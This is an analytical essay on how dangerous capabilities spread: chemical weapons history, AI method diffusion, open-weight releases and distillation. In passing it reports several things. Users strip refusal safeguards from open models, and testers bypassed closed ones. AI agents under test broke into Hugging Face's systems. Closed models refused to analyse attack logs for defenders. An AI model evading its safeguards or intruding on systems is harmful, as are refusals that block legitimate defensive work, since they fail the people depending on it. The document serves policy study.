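The group did make smaller batches of sarin, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994. The following March it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Members had rushed to make the sarin for the subway attack because they expected a police raid. The sarin was of poor quality, and their method of spreading it was also poor. Their attempts at biological weapons seem to have killed nobody.

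Aum's chemists could make sarin in a laboratory, but they could not produce it reliably or make it into an effective weapon. They lacked the tacit knowledge of an experienced chemical manufacturer. They could not ask outsiders for help without giving themselves away, and they worked for an erratic leader whom few dared to contradict, much as Saddam's engineers did.

The need for skill is an unreliable barrier. The group worked on sarin for only about two years before the police raided it, and with more time it might have fixed its factory. It still made and used a nerve agent without state backing, and no such group has come close to doing the same with a nuclear weapon.

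### Giving up chemical weapons

Dozens of countries have chemical industries that could mass-produce nerve agents, which Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to do. A lack of skill or materials therefore can't explain why so few of these countries have chemical weapons.

The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 and did not start again until 1987. The halt did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop, and the Soviet stockpile reached about 40,000 tonnes, the largest any country has declared. The United States gave up fairly little by stopping, because it kept roughly 30,000 tonnes of older weapons. In 1990 the two countries agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. Supporters of the 1987 restart said it had pushed the Soviet Union to agree, but the end of the Cold War is at least as good an explanation.

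The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans these weapons for all its members, now 193. Only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons monitor the destruction of stockpiles and visit ordinary chemical plants. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none has ever done so.

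Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have cheated. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. Russia said in 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons, but Britain blamed it for the nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury in March 2018. Inspectors are much more likely to notice a large stockpile than a small hidden supply, which is easy to keep or replace.

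In MIT News, Kemp cites chemical weapons as an example of what norms can do, and says the few dictators who built them became outcasts and lost power. This overstates the norm's effect. Western governments kept helping Iraq while it gassed Iranian soldiers, and Saddam fell fifteen years after the gas attack on Halabja, for other reasons.

Hardly any government now admits to wanting chemical weapons, although many could make them. The norm against them was probably easier to establish than one against nuclear weapons would be. Well-equipped soldiers can protect themselves against gas, and the major powers still had nuclear weapons, so they gave up relatively little by renouncing chemical ones.

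## How AI methods spread through papers, code and people

Pakistan got its first centrifuge designs from a man who had copied them in secret, whereas AI companies openly shared their methods for years. Many of the researchers these companies wanted to hire came from universities, where careers depend on publishing, and would not have joined a company that kept their work secret.

### The transformer

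In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Earlier language models mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer takes in all the words together and calculates how much each one matters to each of the others, a step called attention. Splitting this work across many chips let developers train much bigger models on much more text.

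Google's researchers tested the transformer mainly on translation. In 2018 OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, trained one to predict the next word in a large collection of books, and it spent the next few years building larger versions. This work produced the GPT series (the T stands for transformer) and, in November 2022, ChatGPT. Arbel and Tokson use the case to show how a company can lose its lead by publishing. Google patented parts of the technology, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla said in an article in Science that he doubts anyone pays for it (quoted in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*).

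The paper explains only part of OpenAI's success. Google's teams could read it too, and they had far more chips. OpenAI got ahead largely because it committed earlier to the idea that models would keep improving as they got bigger and were trained on more text. Even if Google hadn't published the paper, it might not have kept the method secret for long, since all eight authors had left the company by the end of 2023, one of them for OpenAI.

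### The retreat from publishing

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a long technical report that left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and often requiring researchers to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of the researchers: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

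Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. A separate index scores companies out of 100 for how much they reveal about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The criteria also changed that year, so the true fall may be smaller, but some companies clearly became more secretive. Meta, for example, dropped from 60 to 31 and published no technical report for Llama 4.

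According to the Science article, the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues studied all 317 AI start-ups that had ever been worth more than a billion dollars. More than half had never led a scientific paper. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where companies now announce much of their work, so it makes the start-ups look more secretive than they are.

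People in the industry disagree about whether the secrecy slows anyone down. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told Semafor that commercial pressure had reduced the sharing of ideas and that this was one of the things holding AI back. But staff at the leading companies tended to tell Albergotti (2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*) that the secrecy made no difference, because people change jobs so quickly that the research "might as well be published".

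The staff are probably right about their own employers, which can hire from one another. A company in Hangzhou or a university finds it much harder to hire someone who has just left OpenAI, so it loses more when a paper goes unpublished.

### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies have moved less far towards secrecy. Many release their models' weights along with detailed technical reports, as the China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026. They are short of chips, so much of what they publish is about getting more out of each one. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, gives two examples of new attention designs:

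- DeepSeek's "sparse attention" lets a model look back at selected parts of a long text instead of all of it, which saves computing and memory. Z.ai, a Chinese rival, has adopted it.
- Moonshot AI's design handles texts of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at much lower cost.

DeepSeek also published a training method called GRPO in early 2024. The model writes a batch of answers to the same problem, and training favours the answers that score above the batch's average. The usual method needed a second large model to judge the first one's progress. GRPO works without the second model, which saves a lot of compute. Developers in many countries now use it.

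China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. But Chinese companies limit what they disclose. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored in the bottom half of the transparency index, and nearly all the companies in it say little about their training data or compute. A DeepSeek report explains how the model works, but a reader could not rebuild the model from the report alone.

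### Rebuilding a method from hints

A developer can keep its method secret and still reveal enough for others to work it out. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a protein-shape prediction contest by a wide margin. Before DeepMind published the method, a small academic team led from the University of Washington built its own version, RoseTTAFold.

The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew the outline of AlphaFold 2. It compared a protein with related ones, used attention, and went from the raw data to a finished shape in a single system. According to Epoch AI, they did not know the detailed architecture, the training tricks or exactly what the training rewarded. They trained their model for four weeks on 64 chips, using roughly half the compute that AlphaFold 2 needed. With these hints and their own skill, they reached about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about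 90 for AlphaFold 2. Both papers appeared on 15 July 2021, a little over seven months after the contest.

Reasoning models spread faster. When OpenAI announced its first one, o1, in September 2024, it said the model had learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. It also published charts showing that o1 did better the longer it trained and the longer it worked on each problem. But OpenAI withheld the training recipe and, partly to protect its advantage, hid the model's full reasoning from users.

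DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024 and released the finished version, R1, in January 2025. The company already had a strong base model and a reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO. It mainly lacked evidence that training a reasoning model this way was worth a large investment, and OpenAI's o1 provided that evidence. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though Epoch's figure for o1 is largely a guess.

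DeepSeek's spending is harder to estimate. The company reported spending $294,000 on reinforcement learning and about $6 million on the final training of the base model. These figures exclude chips, salaries and failed experiments. The AI Futures Project cites a later estimate that the real cost was closer to $1.6 billion, so a start-up with a few million dollars could not have done the same.

Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic also reproduced the method behind o1, within about two weeks of its announcement. After R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

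DeepSeek made this easier by publishing a paper on R1 that also listed approaches that had not worked. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect for about $30 in a small model that played a number game. This shows how little it can cost to test a published method, though testing one is far from building a frontier model.

### Researchers who change jobs

A company that hires a rival's researchers immediately gets some of their tacit knowledge, which it could not get from papers. The AI Futures Project says companies constantly lure away their rivals' top researchers and question them about technical secrets.

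Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In mid-2023 DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 that had fallen to two. Of those who left in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, returned to Google in 2024 and left for OpenAI in June 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic at almost the same time. Zeki counts 29 authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper, 13 of whom have now left DeepMind.

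Secrecy may have made this worse. DeepMind lost more staff while it was tightening its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules made it less attractive to people who care about publishing. DeepMind's staff also blamed low morale and the prospect of valuable shares at OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, a company that stops its researchers from publishing risks losing them to a rival, where they can use what they know.

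Employers in other industries often slow such moves with non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor for a set time after they leave. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationwide, but a Texas court blocked the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. British law, however, allows reasonable non-competes, and DeepMind has reportedly paid some staff in London to stay out of the industry for up to a year. In China a non-compete can last two years if the employer pays compensation.

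Chinese researchers change employers often. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team in a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). So a method that reaches one Chinese company probably reaches others soon.

### Movement between the United States and China

Far fewer people seem to move from American laboratories to Chinese ones. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at a leading AI conference that year. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States and only ten had returned to China, according to KrASIA.

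The balance of talent has shifted toward China because more Chinese researchers never leave. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. Stan (2026) writes in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Peking and Tsinghua universities lead the study's ranking of where these researchers work. Professors and students there can be excellent without knowing how OpenAI trains its models, so these figures are better evidence of China's ability to invent methods than of its access to American ones.

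A few returning experts may matter more than the averages suggest. In September 2026, Yonglong Tian, a former OpenAI researcher, reportedly became head of the Tencent team that builds models for text, images and other media (TechNode, *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head*, 2026).

China's government has begun to restrict movement in the other direction. In 2025 officials reportedly told leading AI researchers and company founders to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some top staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). The government also reportedly barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore, from leaving China while it investigated the company's sale to Meta.

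New rules that took effect on 15 September let China ban people from leaving if they endanger its "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval to leave too, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

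These curbs could backfire, because ambitious engineers may go abroad before they become important enough to restrict. The United States has no comparable exit rules for AI researchers, but it has made entry harder. In September 2025 it imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, its main visa for skilled foreign workers.

### Theft

An employee who changes jobs may legally take along general skills and experience. It is theft to take files or pass on specific secrets that the old employer has tried to protect.

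Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded thousands of the project's files before he left in January 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, which settled in 2018 by giving Waymo about $245 million of its own shares. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

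The case of Linwei Ding relates more directly to the rivalry with China. Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while he was setting up his own AI company in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

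Both men left digital records of what they had copied. A researcher who remembers which three of twenty ideas worked leaves no record, and a new employer may benefit without asking for anything improper. The courts can deter people from taking documents, but most of the knowledge that moves between AI companies is probably in people's heads.

### How long a method stays secret

The AI Futures Project thinks leaks explain why the big AI companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. The economist Edwin Mansfield found a similar lag in ordinary industries. In his 1985 study of 100 American firms, the details of a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. DeepMind's six-month embargo suggests its managers think half a year's head start is worth having.

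The reasoning models point to a shorter time, but that count starts when OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI had probably finished the model earlier, and the press had reported a secret reasoning project there in November 2023. If that project led to o1, OpenAI kept the method to itself for most of a year before outsiders could see what it did, and R1 came more than a year after those reports.

The well-known examples are the ones that leaked, because outsiders can't count a company's training trick if no rival has discovered it. A fair guess is that rivals can work out the broad approach within two to six months of a public demonstration, while the details take a year or more and some never get out. A method that its owner never demonstrates could stay secret for longer.

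### Why the leader benefits too

Epoch AI doubts that leaks of AI methods help followers much more than leaders. The companies with the most compute also read the academic literature, take apart open models and hire from poorer rivals and universities. They can also pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some methods, including the transformer, also save more compute in larger training runs, so the richest companies gain most from them.

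Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 or 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology spend 10 percent more on research. This gain from other firms' research is useful, but it would not make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

The objection is strongest for written methods. American companies now publish less than they used to, while Chinese companies still describe many of their best ideas in public, so the United States, though ahead, may learn more from Chinese papers than China learns from American ones. China's travel rules suggest that its government also worries about know-how leaving the country.

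Leaders and followers copy each other, but the follower has more to learn. A leader often already knows most of what is in a follower's paper, while a single hint from the leader can save a follower months of work on the wrong idea. Copying therefore probably narrows the gap somewhat. If the leader stopped training new models, its researchers could still learn from what the followers published.

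## Open-weight releases

When a company releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can use the model the same day, without the training they would have to do if the company had published only its method.

### What a recipient gets

On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, its best model at the time. The download was 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), so it would fit on a portable hard drive. Anyone with the file can run the model and study its internal workings, and the developer can't see what they do.

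Developers usually keep the training data, the full code and the results of failed experiments private, so a follower still has a lot to do to build a better model. But a released model can give it a head start. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, it also released six smaller models made by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers.

Hardware also limits who can use open-weight models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running K3. Daniel Commey notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) that a downloadable model is still far from usable for anyone without such equipment.

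People can get around this barrier by renting access to a model, and seven companies were already offering K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights. Small models also catch up with big ones. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. In August Alibaba released a model with 27 billion, few enough to run on a good laptop. It scored one point lower than GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. Small models often have less factual knowledge than such scores suggest, but people who can't run today's best open model may not have to wait long for a similar one they can run.

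### Why nobody can undo a release

To undo a release, a developer would have to find every copy and persuade every owner to delete it. The developer can remove the weights from its own website, but it does not know who else has a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights online.

Governments cannot do much either. Commey points out that China's rules for AI services give Beijing no power to recall copies held abroad, and that American chip controls cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. Licences are also hard to enforce. Meta's prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese users used its models for military purposes anyway.

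A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model a month after releasing the weights can do little except warn people.

### Why safeguards come off

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this takes little expertise or money. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, already has thousands of versions whose safeguards people have deliberately removed. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for something harmless.

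People also bypass the protections on closed models. Testers found hundreds of ways to do this in models from Google and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for every user at once.

Some open models have few safeguards to remove. When the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 risky hacking and biology tasks, the model refused none. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

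A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. This is probably harder to reverse than a refusal, because someone who wants to restore the skill has to find data and train the model on it. But a model that programs well is likely to be of some use to hackers whatever data its developer leaves out.

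### From Llama to Kimi and Ergo

Meta was the first big company to give away models that came close to the best closed ones. After the 2023 leak, it let most businesses use Llama 2 for free. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Meta then reportedly discussed dropping the largest version in favour of a closed model. Meta initially withheld the weights of its next major model, Muse Spark.

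By then the best open models were coming from China. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets people do almost anything with the model. Other Chinese companies followed, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason for the change.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained it to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than other available models. Özcan and colleagues call this comparison a moving target. If each developer compares its model with those already available, every release makes the next one easier to justify.

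Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. It launched K3.1 Pro in October and had released those weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At launch, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had ever scored so highly relative to the frontier.

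Western companies responded that autumn. Meta returned to open weights in October with Muse Spark Open, which Meta says runs on two desktop computers (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The AI researcher Nathan Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese open models that had been better than the best Western one until that week (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 later in October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. In Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo solved 65 percent of the tasks, compared with 59 percent for K3.1 Pro and 85 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

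### Why companies give models away

Zuckerberg argued that open models protect users' privacy and are safer because the public can scrutinize them, and that outside developers would improve Meta's models. Commey notes that a company can also use openness to attract users, set a technical standard or undercut a competitor's product. The company gets these benefits, but any misuse mostly harms other people.

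Amazon (2026) says its customers told it that open weights give them control of their AI. Amazon rents out the computers on which many of these customers will run Ergo. Moonshot lets most people use K3 for free but requires large companies that sell access to AI models to sign a separate agreement.

Open weights give Chinese companies a way to win foreign users who might not send their data to a Chinese service. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. The Chinese government favors open weights because it wants to help other countries build AI with Chinese open models and to have more say in how the world governs the technology (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*).

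Most of these motives are stronger for companies behind the leader. A company with the second-best model cannot charge much for access, so it gives up less by releasing the weights. Meta released Muse Spark Open a few days after launching a better model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Moonshot is an exception, since it releases the weights of its best models.

### Signs that some Chinese companies are closing

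Alibaba did not release the weights of its best model, Qwen 3.7 Max, in May 2026. In July it chose to open the weights of the next version, Qwen 3.8 Max, perhaps because President Xi Jinping had just called for more "open source and openness". But in the same speech Xi asked for AI to be secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

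That month Chinese officials were already talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but the proposal exempted those already public.

Some companies have become more cautious too. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 three days after the first customers got access. When it launched GLM-5.4 in November, it held the weights back for "necessary safety hardening" and gave no release date.

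In December MiniMax reported that its new model, M4, could break modern cryptographic schemes that nobody had publicly broken. The company left some capabilities out of the public version and reserved them for a few approved Chinese research institutions. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that DeepSeek set stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. So far these companies have mostly delayed their releases or limited the capabilities they release, and it is too early to say that China is giving up on open weights.

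### Whom withholding delays

When an AI model is useful for both attacking and defending computer systems, keeping its weights private can delay defenders more than capable adversaries. Commey built a mathematical model of this. Capable adversaries, such as foreign intelligence agencies and organised criminals, can steal the weights, train their own model on its outputs, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. The many people who maintain software or protect the networks of hospitals and small businesses often lack these options.

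Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so its chance of finding one in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has been looking. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). If a group has several independent ways to get one, λ is the sum of their rates.

In the baseline, capable adversaries gain access at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. An open-weight release gives everyone access at once, so it raises each group's probability of access to 1.

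| Group | Average wait without a release | Has access after one year without a release | What a release adds at one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 percentage points |

The release adds more for defenders because more of them would still have been waiting. After two years, it would add only 15 points for adversaries and 25 for defenders. Commey also assumes that the model is slightly more useful to an adversary than to a defender, but at one year this does not reverse the result.

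The result depends on adversaries finding substitutes faster than defenders do. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, and a release then adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders.

### Why this does not show that release is better

The table leaves out opportunists, people who would misuse a powerful model if it were easy to get but would never steal one or build their own. They would gain almost none of the capability without a release, so a release gives them nearly all of it. Anthropic's testers found that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model from Z.ai, took full control of a target program in 4 percent of trials, compared with 6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Earlier models from both companies had never done so. A release gives that skill to many people who had no other way to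 get it.

A release is also permanent, so its harms can continue long after the developer regrets it. Access alone doesn't protect anyone, because defenders still have to find the weaknesses, write fixes and get people to install them, while an attacker needs only one unpatched system.

Commey includes these costs in a fuller model and uses it to compare four policies. With the baseline numbers, the best policy is to give the AI model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone 1.72 years later. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, keeping the AI model behind a service is third, and release with minimal restrictions is last.

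Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, the head start for defenders in 31 percent, keeping the model behind a service in 18 percent, and release with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These shares change a lot with the range of assumptions. For example, keeping the model behind a service came out best in 8 percent of cases with a narrow range and 32 percent with a wide one. Commey chose the assumed values as illustrations and did not estimate them from data, so the results do not show whether a real company should release a real model.

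The model's main weakness, which Commey acknowledges, is its assumption that each group finds its substitute independently. But one of the most important substitutes is another company's open-weight model, which reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day. After such a release, withholding a similar model hardly delays anyone, including opportunists. A company considering a release therefore needs to know how soon someone else will release something equivalent.

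### What openness is good for

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents with commercial closed models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the sensitive records in-house.

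Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that AI that can stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face is also much better at running open models than a typical hospital is. Commey suggests that AI companies could give verified emergency teams special access, which would have solved the same problem without a public release. So the episode is a better argument for giving defenders reliable access than for publishing weights.

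Open-weight releases have clear everyday benefits. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that for many routine tasks, a model that can cost up to 50 times less is good enough. Start-ups can adapt an open model to their own needs, and independent researchers can examine it directly.

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expects open models to matter most for research and for the spread of AI around the world. Researchers in the United States and China did much of their work on Llama when it was the best open model, and many now use Alibaba's Qwen. Lambert thinks open models are probably the only way for most countries to get started on their own AI.

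Neither the developer nor its government can take away a model that someone has already downloaded. This makes misuse hard to contain, but it also protects users from being cut off. According to The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Chinese proposal for export controls worried start-ups and research institutes around the world that had come to depend on Chinese models. Such controls could deny them future versions, but they could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

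### One release supplies everyone

A. Q. Khan's network had to make or buy centrifuge parts for each customer, so every supplier that refused to sell made its work harder. A developer that releases a model's weights does not need to supply each user. If nine countries keep a capability secret and a tenth releases an open-weight model that has it, the nine have delayed its spread only until that release.

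An open-weight release spreads only what its developer has already achieved, so it advances the frontier only if that developer is in the lead. A Chinese company that took the lead after an American halt would have less reason to release the weights of its best model.

A nation that stops releasing weights can avoid being the first to spread a dangerous capability, and can delay its spread until someone else releases it. A longer delay requires every other country that can build such a model to hold back too, because a release from any one of them would make the capability available to everyone.

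## Distillation: learning from another model's outputs

A rival can copy some of a model's skill through distillation, even if the company that made the model never releases its weights. In distillation, one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

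### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. If the text so far is "After lunch she went for a", the teacher might give "walk" a probability of 0.7, "swim" 0.25 and "drive" 0.05. The student learns more from these probabilities than from the same sentence in a book, which shows only the word its author chose.

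In the form of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, the student learns to match all the teacher's probabilities. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss:

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, and qᵢ is the student's. If the student gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.87. The loss reaches its lowest value, 0.75, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

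Hinton's team also softened the probabilities. A model gives each token a raw score zᵢ, then converts the scores into probabilities using pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T). Raising T, the "temperature", above 1 for both models gives unlikely tokens more probability, so the student learns more from them.

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can see all its probabilities. A closed model's service usually returns only text, so a rival has to collect many prompts and answers and train its student to predict the answers:

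L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In this version, x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the answer, and q is the probability the student assigned to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Models learn from human writing in the same way, except that here the teacher model wrote the text.

In the example, the rival might see only "walk". The loss is then 0.69, and the student learns nothing about "swim". If the rival asked many times, "swim" would come up in a quarter of the answers and the average loss would again be 0.87. Training on sampled text therefore pushes the student towards the same target, but takes many more examples. Epoch AI considers the word "distillation" inaccurate for this second method, though nearly everyone in the 2026 dispute uses it that way.

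A strong model can help train another in other ways too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes developers using a strong model to invent practice problems, remove errors from training data and grade the student model's work during reinforcement learning. Almost any model can check a sum, but only a very good one can judge whether a large program still works after being rewritten in another programming language.

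An AI company makes money by having its model answer questions, and any of the answers might help train a competitor's model. Nuclear technology has no equivalent. A state can store a bomb for decades without revealing how it works, and customers who buy electricity from a reactor don't learn how to build one.

### What happened when DeepSeek distilled R1

In the best public experiment, DeepSeek trained six small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, and released them alongside R1. These student models got no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compares R1 with the four students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using AIME (a hard school mathematics competition), MATH (somewhat easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

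| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, so even the largest student is much smaller than it appears in the table.

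Smaller student models score lower, but the size of the drop depends on the benchmark. On MATH, the smallest student keeps most of R1's score, but on AIME it loses almost two thirds. Someone who looked only at MATH would wrongly conclude that distillation transfers nearly all of R1's ability.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, using large-scale reinforcement learning. It scored 47 percent on AIME, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6 percent. For a small model, copying a good teacher worked better than reinforcement learning and cost less. But R1, the teacher, had learned its own skills largely through reinforcement learning, so distillation still depended on someone doing that training first.

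### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI's guess is that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The R1 students saved far more than that on MATH and several-fold on GPQA, and Epoch AI distrusts such large differences between tests. It also looked at two broader cases:

- Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size while training on six times fewer tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it can't take credit for the whole saving.
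- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models are weaker at recalling facts.

One of these cases reduces the data needed and the other reduces the number of parameters, and neither reduction can be converted precisely into compute. "Several-fold" is therefore a loose estimate, as Epoch AI says.

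Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. As an illustration, if a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes that compute four times as effective, the leader still has two and a half times as much effective compute.

### Why it is hard to pass the teacher

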